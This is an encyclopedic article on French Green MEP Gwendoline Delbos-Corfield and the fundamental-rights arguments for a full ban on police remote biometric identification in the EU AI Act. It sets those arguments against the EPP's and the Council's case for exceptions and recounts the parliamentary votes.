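# Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield's case for a full ban on remote biometric identification in the EU AI Act

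## Delbos-Corfield and the proposal she opposed

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament gave its final approval in March 2024. One of the most disputed questions in those three years was whether police may use face-recognition software on camera images to identify people in streets, stations and other public places. This is a form of remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces, gait or other bodily features with a database. The Commission wanted to ban some uses of RBI, with exceptions for the police. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French Green member of the European Parliament (MEP), was among those who wanted a complete ban.

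Delbos-Corfield, who was born in Solihull, England, sat in the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024. Before that she was a city councillor in Grenoble and a regional councillor in Rhône-Alpes. She was a deputy chair of Greens/EFA, a group of Green, regionalist and Pirate members, and worked mainly on Hungary, as the Parliament's standing rapporteur on the rule of law there. Her Green European Journal author page, *Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield*, describes constitutional affairs and the rule of law as central to her policy work, and a YIHR conference profile with the same title adds digital rights. She also sat on the committee of inquiry into Pegasus, the phone spyware that several governments had used against journalists and politicians.

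The civil liberties (LIBE) and internal market (IMCO) committees jointly wrote the Parliament's version of the AI Act. Her group's campaign page, Greens/EFA's *Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield for Vice-President of the European Parliament*, lists her as a substitute member of LIBE. Substitutes may speak in committee and vote when a full member of their group is absent. Parliamentary records show that she was active in LIBE. Its May 2021 opinion on the Parliament's right to initiate laws appears under her name in the European Parliament's *Sophia IN 'T VELD*, the page of a fellow MEP. Minutes show that she spoke on 13 April 2023 about a delegation to Greece (European Parliament, 2023) and on 25 October in an exchange with the chair of the European Data Protection Board (European Parliament, 2023). A roll call includes her vote on a law against online child abuse (European Parliament, 2024). None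 of these parliamentary records concerns the AI Act.

### How remote biometric identification works

To use an RBI system, the police load photographs of the people they are looking for into a watchlist, and software turns each face into a template, a string of numbers that encodes its features. Cameras then film a public place. The software computes a template for every face it finds, compares it with each template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes the operator's threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

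If the operator sets a high threshold, the system misses wanted people whose photograph is old or blurred, while a low threshold makes it flag strangers. The number of strangers flagged grows quickly because every passer-by is compared with every face on the watchlist. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of two different people wrongly matching is *f* = one in a million, and the watchlist holds *N* = 1,000 faces. An innocent passer-by then triggers an alert with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f*, or one in a thousand. In a station with 100,000 passengers a day, that makes about 100 false alerts. If five people on the list also walk through and the system catches all five, roughly 95% of the day's alerts point to the wrong person, even though the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent passengers. Someone who quotes an "error rate" for face recognition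 may mean either percentage.

Unlocking a phone uses the same kind of template for a different purpose. The phone compares the face in front of it with a single template that its owner chose to store. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one comparison, while RBI is one-to-many. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that wanted a ban, distinguishes the two by consent. A person can agree to verification, but EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* points out that anyone who needs to enter a square or a station with face-recognition cameras cannot refuse. Many will not know that their faces are being processed, and *Facial recognition technology* (2019), a paper by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), warns that people who are unaware of the processing cannot challenge its misuse. Supporters of a ban in the Parliament were mostly not worried about phones.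 In the plenary debate on the AI Act, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), the German liberal Svenja Hahn called face recognition very practical for unlocking a phone but said that its use for surveillance in public had no place in the EU.

Real-time RBI identifies people as they pass the camera, or with no significant delay. Post RBI works on recorded images, such as footage from the evening of a robbery. Europol (2020), the EU's police agency, described this kind of use when it told the German MEP Patrick Breyer that its software helped to identify suspects "from images and videos". Both kinds of RBI make the same comparison, but recorded footage gives investigators more time. They can go to a judge and check a match before they stop anyone, but they can also search weeks of recordings and work out where a person has been.

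The legal scholar Catherine Jasserand argued at an industry event that both live and retrospective identification affect people who are not suspects. A live system processes the data of everyone who walks through its field of view, she said, and a retrospective search depends on cameras that record all the time. Biometric Update covered the event in *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*.

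### What the Commission proposed in April 2021

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by risk. Most would face few duties or none, "high-risk" systems would have to meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight, and a short list of practices would be illegal. RBI was on the illegal list, but only where three conditions held at once: the identification happened in real time, in a publicly accessible space, and for law enforcement. Even then the draft allowed police to use it for three purposes:

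- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- the prevention of a terrorist attack, or of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
- finding, identifying or prosecuting a person suspected of an offence on the European Arrest Warrant list that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years.

The police needed approval from a court or an independent authority before each use, except in urgent cases, when they could seek it afterwards. A country that wanted to use the exceptions also had to pass a national law setting out the details.

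The exception for suspects was by far the widest. The arrest-warrant list has 32 categories, which include fraud, corruption and product piracy as well as terrorism and murder. In January 2021, three months before the Commission published its draft, Delbos-Corfield voted against a parliamentary report on the arrest warrant. One reason she gave in *Explications de vote écrites* was the report's call to add crimes against a state's "constitutional integrity" to the list. Her objection concerned extradition, but under the Commission's draft a longer list would presumably also have let police use live face recognition to look for more suspects.

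The ban did not cover post RBI, which the draft treated as high-risk and police could go on using. Nor did it cover a shop or football club that scanned its visitors' faces, because it was not enforcing the law. Only existing data protection rules restricted such scanning. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who analysed the draft for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the restrictions "very limited". She also worried, as Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation* reports, that the AI Act could lower the protection people already had. Existing data protection law was in places stricter than the new "ban", and courts might read the Act as a complete set of rules that member states may not exceed.

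Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected within days. Biometric Update's *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough* reports that he asked for a ban in publicly accessible spaces without the exceptions, and regretted that the Commission had not taken up his earlier call for a moratorium.

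The way RBI works explains why the exceptions drew so much criticism. They limited the reasons for a search and, through the authorisation, its duration and place. They did not reduce the number of faces the system scans while it runs, since finding one missing child in a station means computing a template for everybody there. The cameras, software and watchlist also have to be in place before the emergency. Xabier Lareo, who works for the data protection supervisor, warned in Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* that once a city has installed the equipment for the permitted purposes, other purposes will follow.

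### How the proposal moved through the Parliament

A Commission proposal becomes law only when the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree on one text. Two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, first drafted a position for the Parliament's LIBE and IMCO committees, and each of the other political groups appointed shadow rapporteurs to negotiate on its behalf. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, said they had some 3,300 amendments to reconcile. The committee text then went to the plenary, the full Parliament, where groups could propose further changes. There, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) sought exceptions for the police.

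The Parliament voted on the text in plenary on 14 June 2023. According to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), the vote made the text the Parliament's official position for the talks with governments. In these talks, called the trilogue, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate, and any agreement goes back to the Parliament and the Council for approval.

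An earlier vote, on 6 October 2021, is easy to confuse with this one. In that vote, the Parliament adopted a resolution on police and judicial use of AI, which its *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021) summarises. The resolution, which the Parliament wrote on its own initiative, had political weight but no legal force, and it did not amend the Commission's draft.

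### Delbos-Corfield's documented part

Her first recorded involvement with the subject came more than a year before the Commission's draft. Parltrack's *8 Oral questions of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD*, part of an independent database of the Parliament's work, includes a question dated 1 March 2020 and titled "Facial recognition and identification in publicly accessible spaces". The same title appears in Parltrack's *9 Oral questions of Anna CAVAZZINI*, which covers a German Green colleague, so this was almost certainly a joint question. That fits the Parliament's rules, which require a committee, a political group or at least 5% of members to table an oral question. The question shows an early interest, but its title does not show whether the signatories already wanted a ban.

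Two later documents tie her more closely to the dispute. She was the responsible MEP for a February 2022 study, which means that she sponsored it, not that she wrote it. She also co-signed a March 2023 letter. The table lists both with the most closely related items in her record.

| Date | Her part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2020 | Oral question, apparently joint | Facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces |
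| 19 October 2020 | Plenary speech | Joint debate on digital services and AI, including AI ethics |
| February 2022 | Responsible MEP for a study | Biometric surveillance |
| 28 June 2022 | Oral question | The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms |
| 30 June 2022 | Written question | Mass DNA collection in Europe |
| 16 September 2022 | Written question | "Centaur" and "Hyperion", EU-funded surveillance systems in Greece |
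| March 2023 | Co-signed letter | Biometric surveillance |
| 7 February 2024 | Plenary speech | "Prüm II", automated data exchange between police forces |

She did not speak in either of the main plenary debates, on AI in criminal law on 4 October 2021 and on the AI Act on 13 June 2023. Parltrack's *96 Plenary speeches of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD* has no entry for either, and the verbatim record for the June 2023 debate confirms that she neither took the floor nor filed a written statement. The next day, when the Parliament voted on the AI Act, she spoke about Pegasus. None of the titles in Parltrack's *105 Written questions of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD* mentions facial recognition or the AI Act, and her two written explanations of vote concern the arrest warrant and LGBTIQ rights in Hungary. These lists do not cover committee amendments, so they do not show whether she signed any of those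 tabled to the AI Act in June 2022.

Her silence in the chamber is weak evidence of her views, because groups have only a few minutes of speaking time and tend to give it to the members who worked on the file, and this was not her file. Since she did not speak, most of the spoken arguments for the ban come from other people.

Her main file may still help to explain her position. In the June 2023 debate, the Spanish EPP member Javier Zarzalejos complained that opponents of the exceptions kept bringing up China. He said the debate was about the European rule of law, not China or Russia. Delbos-Corfield had spent four years documenting how a government inside the Union was dismantling the rule of law. Explaining her vote on Zarzalejos's arrest-warrant report, she wrote that such failings undermined trust between member states. That experience may have made a safeguard that depends on an independent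 national court look weaker to her than to Zarzalejos, though this is an inference from her work on other files.

### Who did what in Greens/EFA

Kim van Sparrentak, from the Netherlands, and Sergey Lagodinsky, from Germany, negotiated the AI Act as the group's shadow rapporteurs. Van Sparrentak spoke for Greens/EFA in June 2023 and recalled hundreds of hours of negotiations over a year and a half. Lagodinsky also spoke, urging the EPP to respect the committees' compromise. Other speakers from the group that day were Breyer, Alexandra Geese and Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate Party member who had written the culture committee's opinion.

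Breyer, also a Pirate, was the group's most visible campaigner on the issue. He put his questions to Europol in March 2020, the same month as the oral question on facial recognition. In May 2020 he backed EDRi's call for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, the campaigners' term for untargeted biometric monitoring of people in public spaces. El Bouchikhi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) summarises a workshop his group held on the subject that December. Breyer was shadow rapporteur on the 2021 criminal-law resolution (Greens/EFA press release, *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance*). Greens/EFA's *Face surveillance vs facial authentication* lists Breyer, van Sparrentak and the Dutch member Tineke Strik as the MEPs responsible for a later event on the difference between the two.

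The group also looked for allies outside its own ranks. In September 2021, Biometric Update's *Proposed facial recognition ban in EU doesn’t go far enough* covered a Greens/EFA event where Benifei said that the Commission's draft was a good start but that the EU needed a general ban on facial recognition in public spaces. His support mattered because he later led the Parliament's negotiations. In November 2022, Biometric Update's *Newest leak of EU’s AI Act doesn’t satisfy naysayers on biometric surveillance* quoted Breyer's tactical reason for asking for so much. The national governments held a very different view, he wrote, and so "we need to be very comprehensive in the ban we propose".

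## The fundamental-rights case for a full ban

On 24 June 2021, two months after the Commission published its draft, Delbos-Corfield gave her own reasons for a ban. *Reinforce rights, not racism* (Delbos-Corfield and Meyer, 2021) records her conversation with Laurence Meyer of the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights. Much of it concerns discrimination. Delbos-Corfield said that these technologies "magnify the discrimination" that women, people of colour and other marginalised groups already face. She mentioned a study in which software made far more errors with darker-skinned women than with light-skinned men. That software guessed people's gender rather than comparing them with a watchlist, so its errors are only indirect evidence about remote biometric identification.

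Meyer argued that even software that never made a mistake would lead police to innocent people if they used a database like the Gang Matrix as a watchlist. This London police database included many young black men whom no one had ever accused of a crime. At least on paper, the three exceptions in the Commission's draft would not have allowed a live search for most of the people on it. Meyer's objection then applies to whoever decides that a person is a suspect.

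Delbos-Corfield also told Meyer that one of her biggest concerns was countries with a questionable record on the rule of law. She named Hungary, where the government was restricting the lives of LGBTIQ+ people, and warned that autocrats could use biometrics to "monitor and control the lives of their political opponents and marginalised groups". She also mentioned Belgrade, where Serbia seemed to be installing face-recognition cameras. Better software makes this problem worse because an accurate system is more useful to such a government.

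She ended by saying that the EU had "a real opportunity to ban biometric mass surveillance". She did not discuss the three police exceptions in the conversation. The introduction to Delbos-Corfield and Meyer defines biometric mass surveillance as monitoring that is indiscriminate or "arbitrarily targeted". Someone could accept that definition and still allow a court-approved search for a missing child. Rejecting the exceptions as well requires showing that even such a search is indiscriminate. That argument appeared seven months later in a study that Delbos-Corfield sponsored.

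### The four-step test

Greens/EFA's *Impacts of the use of biometric and behavioural mass surveillance technologies* appeared on 2 February 2022, with Delbos-Corfield as the responsible MEP. The launch announcement, Greens/EFA's *Race to the bottom?* (2022), names the lead researcher as Estelle de Marco, a jurist who specialises in digital technology, fundamental rights and data protection. The reasoning below is hers, not Delbos-Corfield's.

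De Marco starts from the European Convention on Human Rights, the 1950 treaty that binds every EU member state. A government may limit most of the rights in it, but must prove that the measure has a clear basis in law, has a legitimate aim, works, and goes no further than necessary. Lawyers call this the test of necessity and proportionality. The Greens/EFA study applies it to the draft AI Act, the EU regulation on biometric identity cards and a French decree that set up a national biometric database, and De Marco concludes that all three fail.

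A clear law lets people foresee when the state may interfere with them. De Marco objects that the Commission based its draft on articles of the EU treaties that, in her view, do not cover allowing member states to use face recognition in public. She also complains that governments pass such laws over the objections of data protection authorities and courts. An earlier study for the group, *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021), describes police acting with no clear law. In 2017, Brussels airport acquired four face-recognition cameras for the airport police without the knowledge of the body that supervises police data. That body later ruled that this use did not meet the conditions for a lawful deployment. The case supports de Marco's worry, although the supervisor did intervene.

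The police can easily satisfy the second step, because fighting crime and terrorism is a legitimate aim. De Marco objects that governments write purposes that are far too broad, extend laws after adopting them, or allow evidence collected under a terrorism law into any criminal trial. In the AI Act, this criticism most obviously applies to the 32 categories of offence on the arrest-warrant list.

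She writes that the EU and its member states have failed to show that their measures help against terrorism, crime and fraud, despite many requests for evidence. Those requests are fair, but she also says that biometric identification brings no security at all, because it can only identify people who are already under suspicion. That goes too far, because finding such people is the purpose of the Commission's third exception, and locating a murder suspect in a station has some security value.

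The fourth step is the most important for a full ban. Untargeted scanning covers everyone in a place before any of them has tried to do anything wrong. De Marco considers the data it uses among the most sensitive there are, along with DNA. She reads the case law of the European Court of Human Rights as requiring a link between a person's conduct and the reason for collecting that person's data. Unlike a suspect on the watchlist, passengers walking past the camera have no such link, even if a judge limits the search to one station for two hours. SURVEILLE's *D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4*, from an EU-funded research project on surveillance, also includes the effect on people other than the target among the things a legal assessment must address.

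A government could repair the first three failures by writing a clearer law, shortening the list of offences and running proper trials. Only the fourth would remain, so it alone supports a permanent ban. The natural objection is that the intrusion is tiny if the software deletes a passer-by's template within a second. De Marco answers that an unjustified limit on a right is a violation even if the person never suffers from it. This is sound as law, but it assumes that the limit is unjustified, and whether it is depends partly on how small the intrusion is.

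### Self-censorship, innocence and stolen faces

De Marco answers the point about deletion better with her account of self-censorship. People who feel watched may avoid a demonstration or a meeting with someone in a public place. They act on what they believe about the cameras, and they cannot see from the pavement whether a camera is running a search or how quickly the software deletes a template. Even a narrow exception could therefore affect many people. In support, the executive summary of the Greens/EFA study refers to specialists, the European Data Protection Board, the Council of Europe and a German high court, but it gives no measurements of how people behave near such cameras.

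She also argues that monitoring public places negates the presumption of innocence, since it treats everyone as a suspect by default. In its strict legal sense, the presumption protects people charged with an offence, not passers-by. Her practical version of the argument is more convincing. Authorities present biometric matches as highly reliable, so a person the software misidentifies may in practice have to prove the mistake, although under the Convention the authorities should have to prove that the match is correct.

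Theft of facial data is another risk, because people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password, and a thief can try the same data on every other system that uses it. De Marco adds that the authorities have already mismanaged national and European databases. This is a strong argument against storing the faces of a whole population, but a weaker one against a live search with a short watchlist, because the police do not need to keep the templates of people who walk past.

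Her most ambitious claim is that some of the rights at stake cannot be limited at all. She lists the right to hold a belief, human dignity, self-determination and the right to resist oppression. If she is right, the four steps do not apply to these rights, because even finding a missing child or stopping a terrorist threat could not outweigh them.

### Recorded footage, emotions and forecasts

The Commission considered post RBI less dangerous than live identification and left it legal. ActuIA quotes Francesco Ragazzi, the Leiden political scientist who led the 2021 study, as saying that the distinction between the two is irrelevant to fundamental rights, and that identification after the fact can do more harm because investigators can gather more data from more sources. Recordings from many cameras can reveal whom a person met last month, which doctor she visited and which demonstration she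 attended. ActuIA lists eleven EU countries whose police already used face recognition in this way, and eight more that were likely to follow.

Ragazzi's argument does not apply equally to every search. Suppose a shop camera films a robbery and a detective compares the robber's face with photographs of convicted robbers. The link that de Marco asks for exists here, because the person in the picture has apparently committed a crime. The people in the database are also linked to crime, by their convictions. The case for banning post RBI is much weaker for this search than for a search through a month of street footage for everywhere one person has been, or a comparison with the identity photographs of all citizens, where the case is strong.

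Delbos-Corfield was shadow rapporteur on Prüm II, the regulation that lets European police forces search one another's databases automatically. Parltrack's *Activities of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD related to 2021/0410(COD)* lists 83 amendments under her name, and they appear to remove facial images from the system altogether. They kept DNA and fingerprint searches, but only for offences as serious as those for which the Commission's draft AI Act allowed live face recognition of suspects. She apparently accepted that threshold for DNA and fingerprints, but not for faces. The difference is defensible because a camera can collect faces from a distance without anyone noticing, while collecting a fingerprint requires a surface that somebody has touched.

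In the plenary debate on 7 February 2024, Delbos-Corfield said that Prüm II would "reduce the control we have over our own data", according to Biometric Update's *EU’s Prüm II rolls on; will it roll over privacy concerns?* Parliament approved the regulation, which covers facial images, the next day by 451 votes to 94 with 10 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Police cooperation, European Parliament validates new rules on automated exchange of data* (2024).

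Emotion recognition, software that infers a person's feelings or intentions from their face, voice or body, needs a separate argument because it can work without identifying anyone. De Marco argues that it either manipulates people or makes them monitor themselves, and that this contradicts the right to hold a belief. The Convention lets states restrict how people act on their beliefs, but not whether they hold them. She therefore rules out emotion recognition without informed consent, even to fight crime.

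Fear is not a belief, so detecting it in someone's face does not reveal their convictions. But the argument can be repaired. If the software can infer what people think, the state is intruding on their inner thoughts, which the Convention protects absolutely. If it cannot, the measure does not work and fails the third step of the ordinary test.

Predictive policing means using data to forecast who will offend or where crime will occur. De Marco suspects that biometric research has turned to prediction because identification alone prevents nothing. She argues that a democratic state must not restrict anyone's freedom based on predicted behaviour, because doing so denies that people have the free will to choose differently.

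European law does not go that far. Judges refuse bail when they expect a defendant to flee or offend again, and the Convention allows detention that is reasonably necessary to prevent an offence. In those cases, however, a judge looks at what the particular person has done, and that person can respond. A risk score may rest on an address or an age that thousands of other people share. A narrower principle, that no one should ever lose their freedom because of a statistical forecast alone, would avoid this objection, but it would not stop police from using forecasts to decide which streets to patrol.

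### The letter against the French Olympics law

On 17 March 2023, Delbos-Corfield co-signed a letter to the French National Assembly about the bill for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The letter, Greens/EFA's *Vote to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2023), asked the Assembly to delete Article 7, which allowed algorithms to analyse camera images in public places and alert the authorities to certain events. Breyer was the responsible MEP. The 41 signatories included Benifei, several shadow rapporteurs on the AI Act and two members of the conservative ECR group, but nobody from the EPP.

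The signatories feared that people would behave differently if a machine could report them for "anomalous" behaviour. They also saw no proof that such systems worked. They wrote that authorities in France and elsewhere had run many experiments, but had often ended them discreetly and published little about the results. They also objected on political grounds that France would be the first EU country to try to legalise the practice, which would encourage repressive governments elsewhere, and would do so while the Parliament was still negotiating the AI Act. They noted that the Parliament's 2021 resolution had called for a "permanent prohibition" of automated analysis of human features and of other biometric and behavioural signals in public.

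The obvious reply is that Article 7 was not about biometrics. The bill barred the systems from identifying people biometrically, processing biometric data or using face recognition. They were meant to detect predetermined events that might point to a terrorist attack or a serious threat to people's safety. A government decree of August 2023, which the signatories could not have known about, listed eight kinds of event that were very different from a person looking odd, including an abandoned object, a fire, a person on the ground after a fall and a very dense crowd.

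The French government had the stronger argument on the legal wording. EU data protection law counts bodily or behavioural data as biometric only if they can be used to identify a particular person, and a program can detect a fall without identifying who fell. The letter nevertheless asked the Assembly to remove "provisions on biometric mass surveillance", and the campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face used similar language in *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance*.

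The best defence of the letter is that its main worries apply even when no one is identified. A program that looks for suspicious movements has to analyse the movements of everyone in view, and people can censor themselves in front of a camera that does not identify them. Later use of the equipment is also a concern. According to a subsequent bill in the Assemblée nationale, the French experiment could open the way to biometric technologies, including face recognition.

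Ragazzi and colleagues describe a project in Rotterdam that illustrates this worry. Street lamps with cameras and microphones were supposed to detect burglars by their behaviour, without recording anything specific to an individual. The trial ended in March 2021 without enough data for the computer to recognise suspicious movements. By then the local police had already expressed interest in accessing the cameras, which were still in place but switched off when the study came out. Even so, the letter is better evidence of Delbos-Corfield's opposition to behavioural analysis than of her views on RBI, which Article 7 did not permit.

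### A moratorium or a permanent ban

De Marco's study recommends less than the campaign that used it called for. Greens/EFA announced the launch as a discussion of why Europe needed a ban, and Delbos-Corfield had called for one with no time limit. De Marco proposes an "immediate moratorium" on face recognition in publicly accessible places, biometric classification without consent, and the collection of biometric identifiers from all citizens or all migrants. It would last until the EU had created the conditions for a democratic assessment of these technologies, carried out the assessment and put the results to a public debate, after which some of them could presumably return.

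The difference between a moratorium and an outright ban was not always sharp in practice. Ragazzi and colleagues list them as separate positions. But three French senators, Daubresse, de Belenet and Durain, wrote in *La reconnaissance biométrique dans l’espace public* (2022) that supporters of a moratorium in France regarded biometric technologies as inherently harmful to liberty, and people who believe that are unlikely to want the technologies allowed again after a pause.

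De Marco's conditions are also very demanding. She wants parliaments with real power over legislation, independent courts whose rulings governments obey, and data protection authorities that can enforce their opinions, both in the EU institutions and in the member states. With Hungary in the Union, a moratorium on those terms could last for decades. That prospect is the best reply to the charge that the study does not support a ban, but it leaves a contradiction. She claims that face recognition in public violates rights that allow no limits, which would leave nothing for a democratic assessment to decide.

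### Rights that courts weigh

European judges allow limits on most of these rights. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly lets a government interfere with private life for public safety or to prevent crime, when this is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights has derived self-determination from the same right. The right to resist oppression is in the French Declaration of 1789 but not in the Convention. Dignity and the right to hold a belief are much more plausibly absolute, but it is hard to show that a camera comparing faces for two hours violates either.

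The court has not applied de Marco's rule about a link with a person's conduct as strictly as she does. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, including those of people under no suspicion, if strong safeguards apply throughout. The British system failed because its safeguards were too weak. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court found that Moscow police had violated a man's rights to private life and free expression by using face recognition to find him after he protested peacefully in the metro. But it also wrote that such technology needs detailed rules and strong safeguards, above all when it is live. This implies that a state with good enough rules might be allowed to use it.

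This does not defeat the case for a ban, because the court sets only a minimum of protection and the Parliament was free to go further. Weighing competing interests can also lead to a general prohibition. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the court considered the police's reasons for keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted, and rejected the blanket policy. A legislator may reasonably decide that live RBI in public will fail the test so often that forbidding it is better than asking a judge each time.

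Delbos-Corfield's own argument from 2021 supports a full ban better than de Marco's absolute rights do. The result of weighing rights against other interests depends on who does the weighing. If a government controls its judges, requiring their approval for a search does little to protect its opponents. A full ban leaves those judges no searches to approve, which is a good reason to adopt one even if some individual searches would be justified.

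The argument has a gap, though. By de Marco's own description, the draft's prohibition did not apply to public authorities acting for national security, and deleting the three police exceptions would not by itself have changed that. A government could still have used its security service to follow its opponents through the streets.

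## The case for police exceptions and how Parliament voted

A full ban would stop a government that controls its judges from using live face recognition, but it would also stop an honest police force from using it to look for a kidnapped child. The EPP based its case for exceptions on this second effect, and the national governments mostly agreed.

### The EPP's argument

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, told the plenary on 13 June 2023 that MEPs should discuss using AI to protect citizens as well as protecting citizens from AI. His main example in the European Parliament's record of the debate was abduction. He said that 76% of abducted children who die do so within three hours of disappearing. He thought the Commission had struck the right balance by combining a ban with exceptions for missing children, terrorist attacks and serious criminals.

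AMBER Alert Europe, an organisation that works on missing-children cases, gives the same figure in an open letter to MEPs and attributes it to European data and FBI research. The figure covers only children who were later found dead, so it shows how fast the police must act in the worst cases, but not how common those cases are or how many of the children a camera would have found. Lenaers's point about speed still holds, because a ban on live searches removes what may be the fastest way to find a face in a crowd.

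The three-hour figure also points to a weakness in court approval, the safeguard that the EPP stressed most. Krzysztof Hetman, a Polish member of the group, said that only an independent court should be able to authorise a search, and the Belgian Tom Vandenkendelaere wanted the approval to come first. But the Commission's draft, to which the EPP wanted to return, waived prior approval in urgent cases. A search for a child who disappeared an hour ago would be urgent, so the exception with the most public sympathy would often have been used without prior approval.

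Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, described the exception for suspects more broadly than Lenaers did. He wanted police to be able to use face recognition to arrest people for offences that carry at least three years in prison. He accused left-wing groups of putting ideology before security and said they would have to explain themselves to the public. But his German colleague Andreas Schwab said in the same debate that the group wanted only two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* that the EPP's amendment had three, the third for criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant, so Didier's account is closer to the amendment.

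A proposal with only Schwab's two exceptions would have been much easier to defend. EDRi pointed out that the Commission's third exception could lead to cameras on every street to look for people who smuggle exotic plants. Patrick Breyer argued in the debate that courts always have thousands of people on their wanted lists, which would give the police a permanent reason to keep the system running. That objection is strong against the exception for suspects but weaker against a search for one child, although EDRi, citing the European Data Protection Supervisor, replied that police routinely use terrorism and missing children to justify near-permanent surveillance.

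The disagreement was only partly between left and right. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian liberal, opposed a complete ban and wanted courts to be able to approve live face recognition for especially serious crimes. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, opposed both live and retrospective identification. He said exceptions always lead to wider use, first for terrorists and missing children and then for other suspects.

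### The Council's wider exceptions

The national governments agreed their position in the Council in December 2022. *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, by Vrije Universiteit Brussel researchers Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023), explains the background. In June 2021, some governments had asked for a separate law on police use of AI, because the police have a monopoly on legitimate force and duties unlike those of other public bodies. Too few other governments supported this, so the AI Act continued to cover police use.

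The Council kept the Commission's three exceptions and widened the one for suspects. Under its version, the police could also use live identification to find people suspected of offences outside the arrest-warrant list, if national law made those offences punishable by at least five years in prison. The Council was stricter than the Commission in one respect, because it applied the same conditions to private bodies acting for the police.

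The five-year rule is hard to reconcile with Delbos-Corfield's concern about Hungary. Under the rule, whom police may search for with live face recognition depends on each country's criminal code, so a government could make an offence eligible by raising the sentence for it. A court that applied the law faithfully would then have to accept the offence as serious enough.

Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas nevertheless think the Council balanced policing and rights well, and call the Parliament's approach flawed. They argue that a full ban would stop the police from using RBI to prevent an attack or find a missing minor. They also ask why the Commission set conditions for live identification by the police but none for private companies. That is a fair criticism of the draft, but it supports restricting companies at least as much as loosening the rules for the police.

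The governments were not unanimous. According to EDRi, Austria and Germany openly disagreed with the Council's wide use of biometric surveillance.

### The resolution of October 2021

Parliament had already voted once on the principle before the Council settled its position. The civil liberties committee's report on AI in criminal law asked the Commission to ban biometric processing by law enforcement "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". Some MEPs tried to delete that request but lost by 403 votes to 259, with 30 abstentions, according to figures Breyer gave Biometric Update for *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*. The whole resolution then passed by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions.

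The request won more votes than the resolution that contained it, but its wording was easy to support. An MEP who believed that a court-approved search for one child was not mass surveillance could vote for the request and still want the Commission's exceptions. The 403 votes are therefore a poor measure of support for a full ban.

### The committee vote and the disputed deal

MEPs had to be more specific in the AI Act. In early 2023 the lead negotiators agreed a compromise with a complete ban on live RBI. The LIBE and IMCO committees voted on it on 11 May, with a separate vote on the ban because the EPP opposed it. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reports that the committees confirmed the ban by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions, a more comfortable result than expected. They then approved the whole text by 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions.

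The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists the members by name, though it records 83 votes in favour rather than 84. Of the 29 EPP members listed, 26 voted for the text, including Lenaers and Didier. Two voted against and Schwab abstained. Only ten MEPs from all groups had opposed the ban in the separate vote, so most of the EPP members present cannot have voted against it. They probably account for many of the 36 abstentions.

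All eleven Greens/EFA members on the list voted in favour. Delbos-Corfield is not among them, but as a substitute she would not necessarily have voted, so her absence does not indicate her opinion. Four of the seven votes against came from The Left. One of them, Cornelia Ernst, later told the plenary that she wanted a complete ban on face recognition, including retrospective use, so at least one opponent of the text wanted a stricter law.

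The compromise let the police keep a limited form of post RBI. The EPP already had this concession when it voted in committee on 11 May. Agence Europe's report on that vote and the European Parliament's press release, *AI Act*, both describe the exception, and EDRi adds that the text the plenary adopted in June was word for word the committees' text. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'* therefore cannot be right in placing the concession after the group's defeat on 11 May.

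MEPs had until 7 June to table amendments for the plenary, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*. The EPP surprised other groups by again proposing exceptions for live RBI. In the debate, Sergey Lagodinsky asked Schwab whether he found it acceptable to stab his own negotiators in the back. Schwab replied that his group had betrayed nobody. He said it had asked for a separate vote in committee too, and that many members well beyond the EPP wanted a solution for missing children and terrorism.

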